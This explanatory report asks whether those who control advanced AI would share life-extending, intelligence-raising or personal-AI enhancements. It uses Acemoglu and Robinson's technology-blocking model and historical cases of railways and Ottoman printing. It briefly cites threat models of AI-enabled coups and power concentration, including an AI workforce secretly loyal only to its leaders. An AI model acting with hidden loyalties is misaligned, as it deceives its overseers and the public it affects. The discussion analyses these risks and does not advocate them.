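# Would Those Who Control Advanced AI Share Powerful Enhancement Technologies?

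## What would be shared, by whom, and why it is disputed

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may produce technologies that lengthen human life, raise human intelligence, or put far more intelligence at one person's disposal than any human has now. Whoever controls the AI would decide who else gets these technologies, and writers disagree about how widely they would be shared. Some expect a small group to keep the most powerful ones for itself, because a long-lived and very intelligent population would be hard to govern and the group would not need such a population. Others expect the technologies to spread, because giving them away would cost almost nothing and most people would rather see others do well.

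This worry predates today's AI industry. In 2011 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard described a feedback loop in which, once money can buy a bigger brain, the rich use their added intelligence to become richer still, so a small early lead keeps growing. In his account, the most intelligent people eventually speak languages that others can never learn, and most people lose any part in social decisions. The Kurzweil Library's *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity* (2014), a reader's letter to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, presents both sides of the dispute. The reader feared that elites would dominate the new technologies and deepen class division, but also thought that enhancement for everybody might end rivalry and even war.

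### Elites, superintelligence and enhancement

An *elite* is the small group whose decisions control a state, a large company or a key technology. Membership depends on power rather than wealth, so an elite may include a modestly paid official who decides which companies are allowed to buy advanced computer chips, but it excludes a billionaire who runs nothing important.

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Nobody had built it by December 2026. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, many leaders of the top AI companies think it could arrive within three to five years if present trends hold, though other AI researchers are more sceptical. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes a scenario in which cheap machines take over almost all human labour, including scientific research, and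 early versions build better ones. Research speeds up in many fields, including medicine, and soon afterwards ageing might no longer limit human lifespan. The paper assumes this scenario and does not argue that it is likely. If it is roughly right, whoever controls superintelligence also controls the source of most other enhancements.

An *enhancement technology* is anything that raises a person's abilities or lifespan well above the present normal range. Philosophers usually define enhancement more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) limits the word to biomedical interventions that improve people beyond what health requires, which excludes electronic tools. That definition suits medical ethics better than it suits a question about power, because a person with a superintelligent adviser has probably gained more than any pill could give. Personal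 use of very capable AI therefore counts as an enhancement here. According to the encyclopedia, the same intervention can also be treatment for one patient and enhancement for another. Surgery to strengthen an ankle heals an injured cyclist and gives a healthy one a competitive edge. A drug that slows ageing would presumably also delay the diseases of old age, so a government that withheld it as an enhancement would be withholding a medicine too.

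The rest of this report uses three examples. The ageing drug slows ageing for as long as people keep taking it. The intelligence treatment is given once and has a lasting effect. Personal AI is an individual's access to a very capable AI system, which normally runs on the developer's computers.

### Who would decide

The people in control could be heads of AI companies, heads of government, or some of each working together. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post for the newsletter of the research group Forethought, estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and an elected leader teaming up with a leading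 AI company. Routes involving only company leaders add up to about 8%, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which can see the danger coming and has the means to stop it. The figures combine gut estimates with the results of a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so the ranking of the routes is more reliable than the percentages.

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, is less sure that governments would win. The top AI companies are now within a few months of one another. She argues that if AI enormously speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a vast gap in capability, and the police and the army might come to depend on a single company's systems.

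The dispute was still unsettled in December 2026. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said in August that he feared too few people could control AI, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*. On 29 September, executives of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, points out that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to impose sanctions. Wealth from AI was already concentrated. At the close of Anthropic's first day of trading, on 19 November, its roughly 5,300 founders and employees held stakes worth $433 billion, about as much as the combined wealth of the poorest third of American households. Herbst (2026) relays this comparison from Steven Rattner, a former Obama official,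 in *Fourteen to One*. Such wealth shows how small a group stands to gain first, though it does not by itself give anyone control of the technology.

### Products, use and control

People often mean different things by "sharing" AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found in *Democratising AI* that AI companies use "democratisation" in four senses: spreading the use of AI, its development, its profits, and the power to make decisions about it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, divides sharing between countries into sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. For enhancement technologies, the most useful distinction is whether the recipient ends up with products, use, or control.

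Products are the medicines, goods and income that AI makes possible. An elite can share these without sharing access to the AI itself. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI system for discovering drugs. It could easily be used to find new poisons, so perhaps only a few licensed researchers should use it, while the medicines they find go to anyone who needs them. Income can be shared in the same way. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). People can receive money from a fund without having any say over the AI systems that generate it.

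Use means that people work with the AI itself, under rules the developer sets. OpenAI's ChatGPT is an example. OpenAI reports a billion users but concedes that broad access is "only part of the equation". The developer sets the price, decides what the system will refuse to do, and can close an account. Clare and colleagues warn that a state relying on a foreign AI system similarly gives the supplier leverage over it.

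Control means that the recipient can act even when the original owner objects. People get it when a company publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, when they hold voting shares, or when a public body can overrule the developer. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, distinguished control from other kinds of sharing in a private email of January 2016, which the company published in 2024. He wrote that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) quotes the line as evidence that "democratisation" has come to mean giving users access but no say in the design.

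Sharing shifts power only when the recipient can carry on after the giver changes his mind. People given the ageing drug could not keep taking it if the supply stopped. A government that supplied it to everyone would have a healthier population and all the powers it had before, and arguably more, since it could threaten to cut people off. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a society like this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. In it, the public grows rich and votes for whoever offers the best material benefits, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and what people get to read and hear.

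Openly sharing a model's weights shifts power away from its original owner. Seger and colleagues recall that in 2023 Meta restricted the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, but someone leaked them within about a week and Meta could not get them back. Giving people votes also shifts power, because it lets them overrule the owner. One person gains little from a single vote among millions, or from a downloaded model without the hardware to run it, but taken together, copies and votes limit what the original owner can do.

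The intelligence treatment is a product, but nobody can take it back, and it changes what people are able to do. So although sharing products need not shift power, sharing some of them might.

### The argument that elites would withhold

The pessimistic argument runs as follows. The title after each step names the section that tests it.

1. A few people will control superintelligence. (See *Why AI developers release or hold back their strongest models*.)
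2. Enhancements make the people who have them harder to rule. (See *Why rulers sometimes block technology that would enrich them* and *Printing, schooling, encryption and satellite positioning*.)
3. Those in control will no longer need other people. (See *Whether elites would still need the population*.)
4. So those in control will withhold enhancements from everybody else. (See *What the evidence supports*.)

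"A few" can mean many more than 25 people. The argument would apply equally to a ruling circle of several thousand, with families and allies, so a low figure for the most extreme outcome is only partly reassuring. A small group could also gain control without a dramatic seizure of power. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that project leaders will hide their most advanced AI from the public and from rivals, which would leave a few dozen people in charge of it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) add in *AI-Enabled Coups* that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, perhaps secretly. A personal AI adviser that answers to its maker would not make its users harder to rule either.

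The second premise rests on an old fear among rulers that a useful new technology may make them more likely to lose power. Economists call this the political replacement effect. People with better judgement and advice might organise sooner and see through propaganda, and if they also lived to 200, they would have more time to do so.

For the third premise, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that societies have served human interests reliably only because economies, states and cultures needed human participation. If that need disappeared, they argue, so would the incentive to serve people. The economic version of this claim is called the intelligence curse. Similarly, Bostrom and colleagues argue that a regime with automated security and surveillance could survive without the support of the public or even the wider elite, and so could keep more of the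 national output for itself.

These premises do not establish the conclusion. An elite that stops needing people loses one reason to share with them, but it does not thereby gain a reason to refuse. That reason would have to be fear of an abler population, which should shrink as superintelligence improves. A ruler whose AI outthinks every human and whose police are machines has little to fear from subjects who are merely much cleverer than before, though he would still have reason to fear subjects with AI as good as his own. The argument therefore looks strongest for withholding control of the AI and weakest for withholding the ageing drug. It also looks stronger for a transition period, when those in control are ahead but could still lose, than for the settled future that people usually picture. This offers limited reassurance, because the transition could determine what follows. 80,000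 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that people who gain power through AI would probably use it to entrench themselves.

Elites may also withhold technologies for legitimate reasons, such as preventing misuse. A system that discovers drugs, for example, can also be used to find poisons. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an owner fears misuse or rivals, and many owners will fear both.

### The argument that elites would share

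The optimistic argument has more premises, and each gives a separate reason to share:

1. Superintelligence makes sharing very cheap. (See *Whether a small share from the very rich would be enough*.)
2. Improved people benefit everyone, including the elite. (See *Enhancements that help everyone and enhancements that only help you win*.)
3. Rival companies and states compete to supply enhancements. (See *Vaccines and medicines: how life-lengthening technologies reached other people*.)
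4. Most people, powerful ones included, wish others well. (See *What developers have promised and what could hold them to it*.)
5. So those in control will share.

If supplying the whole world with the ageing drug costs an owner almost nothing, he needs only a little goodwill to do it. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the writer Scott Alexander takes seriously the prospect that inherited fortunes will fix everyone's rank for good once AI does all the work. But he allows that such a world might be so rich that a tiny amount of redistribution would let the poor live like kings. He also thinks it quite likely that governments would tax the fortunes down, if voters still have a say by then.

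The benefits enhanced people bring are clearer for some enhancements than for others. A healthier population costs less to care for, and a smarter one makes discoveries that the elite can also use. But the prospect of more discoveries is a weaker reason to share enhancements if AI already makes all the discoveries, as the pessimists assume in their third premise.

Competition already has some effect on access to AI. Clare and colleagues note that people in over 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced models is falling fast. Markets may spread much of the benefit even without generosity. But if Cotra is right about how a short lead could grow, there may be only one supplier, and so no competition, when it matters most.

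Goodwill is the hardest premise to assess, because nobody has ever held power of this kind and the people who win it may not be typical. Bostrom and colleagues offer an argument that relies on it less. Most people would rather have certain power over their own life than a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none, even though the average number of lives is the same. Because nobody yet knows who will control superintelligence, people with this preference have a selfish reason to agree now that the winner will share, though the winner might not keep the agreement.

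The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Low cost and goodwill are reasons to give people products, and competition is a reason to sell them access. None of these gives an elite much reason to hand over control, which the pessimists have most cause to think it would keep. A future in which everyone takes the ageing drug and almost nobody has a say over the strongest AI would fit both arguments fairly well. The main disagreement is over the intelligence treatment and more capable personal AI, where much depends on how much rulers fear a more able population.

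## Why rulers sometimes block technology that would enrich them

A ruler who taxes his subjects has a reason to want them more productive, because his revenue grows with their output. Fear of an abler population will lead him to refuse a useful technology only if it outweighs the revenue he would gain. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) models when this happens, to explain why some nineteenth-century monarchs resisted railways and factories that would have made them richer.

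Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a powerful group has good reason to block a technology only if it would weaken the group's hold on power. Their model focuses on this threat, which they call the political replacement effect. They find incomplete the older explanation that powerful groups block whatever would cost them money, as canal owners might fight a railway, because a group strong enough to keep a technology out is also strong enough to let it in and take a share of the gains.

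### The ruler's choice

The model contains a ruler, his citizens and an endless supply of people who would like his job. Each period runs like this:

1. The ruler decides whether to adopt a new technology. Adoption is free and multiplies output by α (alpha), so α = 1.2 means 20% more output.
2. Chance sets the cost of replacing him, as a share of output. The cost can be negative, for instance if he is so incompetent that removing him is a gain in itself.
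3. The citizens see the cost and either keep him or replace him.
4. A newcomer makes his own decision about the technology. He always adopts, because the citizens have already made their choice for that period.
5. Whoever is now in power taxes the citizens as heavily as he can without driving them into work he can't tax. A deposed ruler gets nothing from then on.

Two numbers describe the political risk. Entrenchment, μ (mu), is the average cost of replacing a ruler who has adopted the technology. At μ = 0 he has no advantage over a challenger, and at μ = 0.5 or more the citizens never find it worthwhile to remove him. The second number, γ (gamma), is at least 1 and measures how much adoption weakens his position. The average cost of replacing a ruler who refuses the technology is γμ, so at γ = 2.5 it is two and a half times as high as for one who adopts. In either case, the actual cost is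 equally likely to fall anywhere within 0.5 of its average.

If the ruler has adopted the new technology, a successor would give the citizens the same technology, so they keep him unless the cost of replacing him is negative. They do so with probability ½ + μ. If he has refused it, a successor would bring them an extra α − 1 of output, so they keep him only if replacing him would cost at least that much. The probability of that is ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

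Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so let P[ ] cut off any value outside that range. While he stays in office, the ruler's income is proportional to output, and adoption multiplies it by α. He therefore adopts when

αP[½ + μ] ≥ P[½ + γμ − (α − 1)].

The left side is the value to the ruler of adopting the technology, and the right side is the value of refusing it. On both sides, 1 stands for the value of certain survival with the old technology. The ruler's patience does not appear because in this version it affects both sides equally, so a ruler who expected to live to 200 would follow the same rule as one who expected to die at 80.

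The ruler's fear enters the model through γ. If γ were 1, adoption would make him both richer and safer, and he would never refuse. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest several reasons why γ may be higher than 1. New technology can enrich a rival group, as factories enriched the middle class. It can also move the danger to places the ruler isn't watching. A king with ten regiments and ten provinces, two of them rebellious, can station five regiments in each of the two. If any of the ten might rebel after an upheaval, he has only one regiment for each. There is also a selection effect, because a ruler has lasted this long by suiting present conditions and may not suit new ones.

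### Why partly secure rulers block

Take a technology that raises output by 20% (α = 1.2) and erodes the ruler's position substantially (γ = 2.5).

| Entrenchment (μ) | Value of adopting | Value of refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.60 | 0.30 | Adopt |
| 0.3 | 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 | 1 (cut off from 1.05) | Block |
| 0.5 | 1.2 × 1 = 1.20 | 1 (cut off from 1.55) | Adopt |

The ruler with no advantage adopts the technology because refusing would cut his chance of survival from 50% to 30%. The highly entrenched ruler adopts it because he is safe either way and gains revenue. A ruler between these two is certain to survive if he refuses but has an 80% chance if he adopts. A 20% rise in revenue does not make up for that risk, so he blocks the technology.

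With these numbers, rulers block the technology only when μ is between about 0.23 and 0.33. Acemoglu and Robinson give a formula for the lower limit. There is an upper limit because once μ is high enough that refusing guarantees the ruler's survival, raising it further only makes adopting more attractive. The technology also has to be fairly threatening. For a 20% gain, no ruler blocks unless γ is above 2.1, so that refusing makes him more than twice as costly to remove.

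Rulers have more reason to adopt a technology when it raises output more. Any ruler with μ of zero or more has at least an even chance of surviving adoption. If the technology at least doubles output, adopting it is therefore worth at least 2 × ½ = 1, while refusing it is never worth more than 1. So in the basic model, rulers never block a technology that doubles output, however threatening it is.

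Superintelligence and its products could presumably do much more than double output, so the model implies that rulers would adopt them. But that guarantee depends on the model's assumption that adoption can shrink a ruler's advantage over his challengers but can't turn it into a disadvantage. A ruler who thought he had only a 30% chance of staying in power after a doubling would value adoption at 0.6 times his current income, and would refuse if refusing kept him safe. The model also assumes that twice the income is worth twice as much to him, which is doubtful for someone who is already very rich.

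### Fixed rents, foreign threats and education

In the basic model, the ruler's only income is taxes, which rise with output. Real rulers also enjoy benefits that don't grow with output. Acemoglu and Robinson add a fixed rent from holding office, where rent means income from controlling something scarce. They have in mind the dues that landowners drew from serfs, but note that such benefits need not be money.

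Fixed rents make blocking more likely because adoption puts them at risk without increasing them. Suppose a ruler has a 70% chance of surviving a doubling of output and is certain to survive without it. If taxes supply all the value of his office, adoption is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 times as much as blocking, so he adopts. If four-fifths of the value is fixed, doubling the rest makes the office worth only 1.2 times as much. Adoption is then worth 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 times as much as blocking, so he blocks. With fixed rents, doubling output therefore no longer guarantees adoption. The model with fixed rents probably better describes modern heads of government and of companies, who tend to value the position itself at least as much as the revenue.

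This kind of blocking can end, though it could take a very long time. New rulers always adopt new technology, so output rises a little each time a ruler falls, and tax income may eventually become much larger than the fixed rent. After that, even established rulers adopt, provided they would have done so without the rent.

Foreign threats, by contrast, encourage rulers to adopt new technology. In the model, a more productive country is harder to invade, and a ruler loses power if his country is conquered. Suppose the ruler at μ = 0.3, who blocked by a narrow margin, now has a neighbour with an even chance of conquering him if he doesn't adopt. A 20% rise in output would lift his chance of avoiding conquest from 50% to 60%. Adopting is now worth 0.96 × 0.6, or about 0.58, and refusing is worth 0.5, so he adopts even though he is as afraid of his own people as before.

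An educated workforce gets more out of new technology, so a ruler loses more by blocking it. But Acemoglu and Robinson add that educated people may find it easier to organise against the ruler, so he may decide not to educate them. Education is the paper's closest parallel to the intelligence treatment. A ruler has more to gain from letting people use new tools once they are more intelligent, but that does not mean he would choose to make them more intelligent.

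### Why nobody can pay the ruler to accept the risk

When the ruler blocks a technology, everyone else loses more than he saves, so it should be possible to pay him to accept it. In the example at μ = 0.3, adopting is worth only 0.04 less to him than refusing. Suppose the citizens promised him a pension worth a fifth of his office's current value if they ever removed him. With a 20% chance of removal, the pension would add 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the value of adopting and close the gap. The country could easily afford it out of the 20% increase in output.

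But the pension falls due only after the old ruler has lost the power to collect it. By then the citizens have the technology, the new ruler controls the treasury, and both gain by keeping the money. The old ruler can foresee this, so he has no reason to believe the promise. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a promise fails to persuade because whoever makes it will later be free to break it and will gain by doing so. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that there is no credible way to compensate elites who have already lost power.

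People on the other side of the bargain face the same problem. A ruler who keeps a technology for now and promises to share it once he is secure is asking others to trust a promise they won't be able to enforce. (*What developers have promised and what could hold them to it* covers AI companies' pledges.) So elites who give way tend to want some lasting power rather than a payment. In the German Empire, founded in 1871, Prussia held 17 of the 58 votes in the federal council, enough for its conservative elite to block most national laws it disliked. When industrialisation pushed down land rents, Prussian landowners could still obtain protection for their crops.

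### Railways and factories

The nineteenth century offers a rough test, because the same machines were available to many governments at once. Acemoglu and Robinson use the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates of industrial output per head, measured on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. Between 1800 and 1913, Britain rose from 16 to 115, the United States from 9 to 126 and Germany from 8 to 85. Austria-Hungary rose only from 7 to 32, and Russia from 6 to 20.

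Acemoglu and Robinson explain the difference by how secure the elites were. British landowners controlled politics at the start of the nineteenth century but did not resist industry, although it created rivals for power. The House of Lords protected their interests until after 1906, they extended the vote in stages, and many had money in trade. Prussian landowners were more hostile at first, and in the first half of the century they opposed factories in the east of the country because they feared socialism. They accepted industry after the 1848 revolutions, when they formed an alliance with the industrialists. The longer working paper, Acemoglu and Robinson (2002), describes American politicians as too weakly entrenched to block industry, since they faced real party competition and a broad white male electorate.

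On this account, monarchs and nobles in Russia and Austria-Hungary were strong enough to block industry, and wanted to because their hold on power was insecure. They also drew large rents from serfs or other dependent peasants. Kankrin, finance minister to Nicholas I of Russia (reigned 1825 to 1855), complained that railways encouraged "frequent and useless travel, thus fostering the restless spirit of our age". After Russia lost the Crimean War, the next tsar, Alexander II, decided that backwardness had left the country exposed. He built railways on a large scale, freed the serfs and reformed the courts. The old fears proved reasonable, as strikes spread through the new industrial towns in 1902 and 1903 and revolution followed in 1905.

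The turn after the war fits the model well, but the story about railways before it fits less well. Acemoglu and Robinson write that Russia built only one line under Nicholas. But *Polemics of the 1830-1840s on Railway Transport Role* (Kolpakov, 2021) describes two, a short one from St Petersburg to Tsarskoye Selo that opened in 1837 and a long one to Moscow that opened in 1851. By the end of his reign Russia had a little over 1,000 kilometres of track, which was still only about 1.5% of the world's total.

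The ministers' objections were also largely about money. The treasury had borrowed heavily to fight Turkey and put down a Polish uprising. *The First Main Line in Russia* (Levin, 2021) quotes Kankrin's view that a railway from St Petersburg to Kazan was several centuries premature, and that locomotives would consume the forests because Russia lacked coal. According to Kolpakov, Kankrin did fear unrest, but from peasants who would lose their income from carting goods. Nicholas, who had the most power to lose, wanted railways, and in early 1842 he overruled nearly all his ministers and ordered the Moscow line.

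This matters because adoption is free in the model, so fear is the only reason a government would have few railways. A real government might also have few because it can't afford them. The case for political fear in Russia therefore rests less on railways than on the regime's attitude to factories and schools, which the historians quoted by Acemoglu and Robinson link to a fear of revolution.

Austria offers better evidence of motive. Emperor Francis I turned down a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". *Named for Imperial Highnesses*, an online history of Habsburg railways, also says that he saw the banker Salomon Rothschild's proposal as a danger to absolute monarchy. But Francis died in 1835, his successor approved the line, and trains reached Brno from Vienna in 1839. Acemoglu and Robinson hold that policy otherwise stayed the same until the revolution of 1848, which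 is hard to reconcile with what the government did. It set up a state railway directorate in 1842, as Linsboth recounts in *All ways lead to Vienna*. By 1846 Austria had 1,367 kilometres of track, nearly as much as France's 1,459, according to figures in *Into an Uncertain Future* (2009), a study of railways and liberalism in the empire.

The Austrian monarchy dropped its opposition to railways without a revolution or a lost war, but it kept a close watch on passengers. Early travellers had to collect a police permit the day before they left, have it stamped at their destination and hand it back on their return. Nicholas I of Russia built the Moscow line with state money to keep it under government control. His government had earlier refused an Austrian engineer, Franz Anton von Gerstner, who wanted a 20-year monopoly on Russian railways. Japan's rulers, frightened by the arrival of an American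 fleet in 1853, left much of the new industry to a few wealthy families close to the government and adopted a constitution that kept real power with the oligarchy.

In the model, γ is a given property of the technology, but these governments treated γ as something they could reduce. They adopted the machine along with rules that made it less dangerous to them. An AI developer that monitors its users and can close their accounts is in much the same position.

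### How far to trust the model

Acemoglu and Robinson call their historical interpretations "necessarily speculative", partly because nobody measured how entrenched rulers such as Francis I were. That makes it easy to infer a ruler's security from what he did. In their 2002 working paper, they discuss the Ottoman Empire and China, whose rulers look highly entrenched and yet resisted change. They suggest that these rulers were less secure than they appeared, since many sultans were deposed and beheaded, or that change would have eroded their power unusually fast. Either may be true, but the theory is hard to test if both a ruler's security and the threat from change can be adjusted to fit what happened.

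A later study, *Testing the political replacement effect* (Leonida, Patti and Navarra, 2012), at least fixed its measures in advance. Using data on 102 countries from 1980 to 2005, it found, as predicted, that governments reformed more when political competition was very low or very high than when it was in between. According to *Why Economic Backwardness Persists*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the study measured economic reform with an index of economic freedom and political competition on a scale from full autocracy to full democracy. The article also reports that reform was greater where the risk of international violence was higher, as the model predicts, and smaller where corruption was higher. Education had no strong link to reform.

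This supports the claim that rulers in the middle are the most likely to block technology, but only indirectly. The study tested market reform, which threatens a government in different ways from a new drug or machine. A scale of autocracy is also a poor guide to a ruler's safety, since even an absolute ruler may be vulnerable to a plot.

### An owner who can use the technology alone

The ruler in the model can profit from a technology only by letting his citizens have it, because his income is a tax on what they produce. The owner of a very capable AI can refuse to share it and still use it himself to run companies, design weapons or make better decisions. The illustration below shows how this changes the model and is not from Acemoglu and Robinson.

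Suppose that private use multiplies the value of the owner's position by κ (kappa), and that sharing multiplies it by α, which includes what he gets from using the technology himself. Suppose also that people treat an owner who keeps it to himself like a ruler who refuses it, and would replace him with someone who shares. He then shares when

αP[½ + μ] ≥ κP[½ + γμ − (α − 1)].

When κ = 1, private use is worthless and the original rule applies. If α stays at 1.2 and γ at 2.5, and private use is worth half as much as sharing, then κ = 1.1.

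| Entrenchment (μ) | Share | Use alone | Block entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

Owners no longer block the technology entirely, but more of them decline to share it. The range of μ in which other people go without it widens from 0.23–0.33 to about 0.17–0.42. A large gain also no longer guarantees sharing. In the original model, the ruler always allowed a technology that at least doubled output. Here, sharing is certain only if it is worth at least twice as much to the owner as private use. An AI that multiplied his position by 100 if kept private and by 110 if shared would not meet that condition.

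Secrecy makes the owner of a technology more likely to keep it to himself, because people can't punish him for withholding something they don't know exists. With the same numbers, an owner who could keep the technology secret would withhold it at any μ between about 0.03 and 0.42. That range covers almost everyone who has some advantage over his rivals but is not yet safe.

The prediction for an insecure elite depends on how insecure it is. An elite with no advantage shares the technology, because someone else will replace it if it doesn't. An elite with a useful but fragile lead keeps the technology to itself, or shares it only in forms it can monitor and withdraw. This could be a company a few months ahead of its rivals, or a government that fears losing the next election. Even the weakest elite might stop sharing if private use of the technology also made that elite harder to remove. In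 the top row of the table, private use would need to raise the elite's chance of survival from 30% to about 55%. AI that replaced soldiers and officials could plausibly do that (see *Whether elites would still need the population*).

A secure elite shares the technology whenever it gains something extra from other people using it. That extra gain is 0.10 in the bottom row. If AI already did all the useful work, the gain might be zero, and a small drawback or a little goodwill could decide whether the elite shares. Secure rulers in the original model adopt technology because they profit from what their subjects produce, so their good record of adopting it is weaker evidence about an elite that doesn't need its subjects to produce anything.

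Enhancements would also differ in how much they erode an elite's position. An elite could cut off the supply of the ageing drug, so the drug's γ is probably close to 1, and even a nervous elite has little reason to refuse it. The intelligence treatment looks more like mass education, but would take effect faster. Personal AI could have almost any γ, depending on who can read the conversations and switch it off.

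An elite's security can also change while it decides whether to share. An owner at μ = 0.3 who keeps the technology and uses it to strengthen himself may reach 0.5, and in the model, he then shares it. The elite might therefore share the ageing drug, and perhaps the intelligence treatment, some years after getting them, and only once it had nothing left to fear from the public.

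## Printing, schooling, encryption and satellite positioning

Books, schools and private messages are a closer match for the intelligence treatment and personal AI than railways and factories are, because they change what people know and whom they can organise with rather than what they can produce. Some elites withheld them, but others spent heavily to spread them, which counts against the view that elites generally withhold whatever makes people harder to rule.

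### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Germany around 1450, and by 1480 western Europe had more than 110 presses. Muslims in the Ottoman Empire had none until 1727, when Sultan Ahmed III allowed İbrahim Müteferrika and a partner to print in Ottoman Turkish, then written in Arabic script. People in the empire had known how to print long before that. Jewish immigrants from Spain and Portugal opened a Hebrew press in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians had their own by the 1560s.

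*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) attributes the delay to the sultans' reliance on religious scholars. A sultan could collect more tax when his subjects believed he had a right to it, and the scholars encouraged that belief by giving the Friday sermon in his name and issuing opinions on how much he could take. A sixteenth-century chief jurist, Ebu's-su'ud, ruled that a tithe need not be a tenth and could be as much as half, depending on what the land could bear. The scholars' authority came from their control of learning. A student earned the right to pass on a text by reading it aloud to a teacher and showing that he understood it. Cheap books would have let people learn without a teacher, and the scholars, who were the sultan's most useful supporters, would have lost their influence.

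Here the ruler fears that he will stay in power but collect less, whereas in Acemoglu and Robinson's model he fears that someone will replace him. He can also permit some uses of a technology and forbid others, instead of adopting or refusing all of it. Let θ (theta) be the level of output that the permitted uses make possible, with θ = 1 if he permits none. Let λ (lambda) measure how those uses affect the share of output he collects. His revenue is then proportional to θe^(λθ). If λ is positive, the technology raises both output and his share, so he permits all of it. If λ is negative, his share shrinks as output grows, and his revenue peaks at θ = −1/λ.

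Suppose that unrestricted use would triple output, and set the ruler's revenue without the technology at 1.

| Effect on his share (λ) | Revenue with unrestricted use | Output he permits (θ) | Revenue at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 2.01 | 3 (everything) | 2.01 |
| −0.5 | 1.10 | 2 (some uses) | 1.21 |
| −1.5 | 0.15 | 1 (nothing) | 1.00 |

The ruler in the middle row would gain even from unrestricted use, but he gains more by limiting it, so a ruler may ration a technology that benefits him. Enforcement also costs money, and Coşgel and colleagues point out that banning a typeface is cheaper than inspecting every title. They argue that this is why the sultans let minorities print in their own alphabets while keeping Arabic type off the presses.

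The same rulers adopted firearms quickly. The Ottomans first encountered them in the 1380s, and within a few decades the Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, were using them. By the middle of the sixteenth century most Janissaries carried guns. Guns helped soldiers conquer new taxpayers and get money out of existing ones, so λ was positive. But provincial cavalrymen got firearms later, partly because early guns were poorly suited to horsemen and partly because the government wanted to limit the spread of weapons in the countryside.

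European rulers had less reason to fear the press. By 1450 they relied less on the Church for their authority, universities had already taken over much of book production, and a printer who got into trouble in one state could move to another. The scribes' guild of Paris delayed printing there by only about 20 years. European governments still censored individual works, and some printers of Protestant books were executed.

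Coşgel and colleagues think the sultans relented because religious scholars had become less useful to them. Top posts often passed within families, with 11 families supplying half of the 58 chief jurists appointed between 1708 and 1839, and corruption had damaged the scholars' reputation. Sultans increasingly relied on local notables to collect taxes, and the notables' influence did not depend on controlling books. Ahmed III still licensed only Müteferrika and his partner, excluded religious subjects and had scholars check the texts. The industry produced only 33 books in the rest of the century. The state lifted the ban on Islamic subjects in 1802, and six new presses published 278 books in the decade after 1831.

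### Did the sultans ban printing at all?

Many histories cite an edict by Bayezid II, dated 1483 or 1485, that threatened printers with death, and say that Selim I renewed it in 1515. Nobody has found either document. Coşgel and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that other evidence points to a severe restriction on printing.

The historian Kathryn Schwartz traced the story that Ottoman sultans banned printing to a French book of 1584, according to her colleague Blair (2023) in *Contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*. The book's author, André Thevet, had travelled in the Near East but knew no Arabic, and he gave no evidence. Schwartz found only two decrees by sultans about printing, and neither banned it. In 1588 Murad III ordered officials to stop people interfering with European merchants who sold Arabic books, and the decree of 1727 authorised Müteferrika's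 press. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), Schwartz argues that the story began with European scholars who wanted to explain why the Ottomans seemed inadequate. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* also calls the claims of a ban unfounded.

A narrower restriction on Arabic type remains plausible. In *The Müteferrika Press*, Sabev (2025) agrees that the archives contain no trace of the early edicts, but he collects reports from people who lived or worked in the empire. Pierre Belon, a French naturalist who was in Istanbul in the late 1540s, wrote that Jewish printers there could not use Arabic type. In 1634 a Jewish book collector planned to print an Arabic text in Hebrew letters because, he wrote, "the Turks do not want it".

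Weak demand may explain as much as any restriction. The Medici press in Rome printed Arabic works of medicine, geometry and geography in the 1590s. According to Sabev, 810 copies of the medical book, 1,967 of the geometry and 1,129 of the geography were still unsold in Florence in the eighteenth century. The French scholar Antoine Galland saw an Istanbul bookseller struggle to sell the printed medical book even though its price was much lower than that of handwritten copies. Müteferrika blamed a shortage of skills, writing that earlier statesmen had considered a press but could find nobody to run it. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, describes Müteferrika's venture as close to an accident in a society that was not ready for it.

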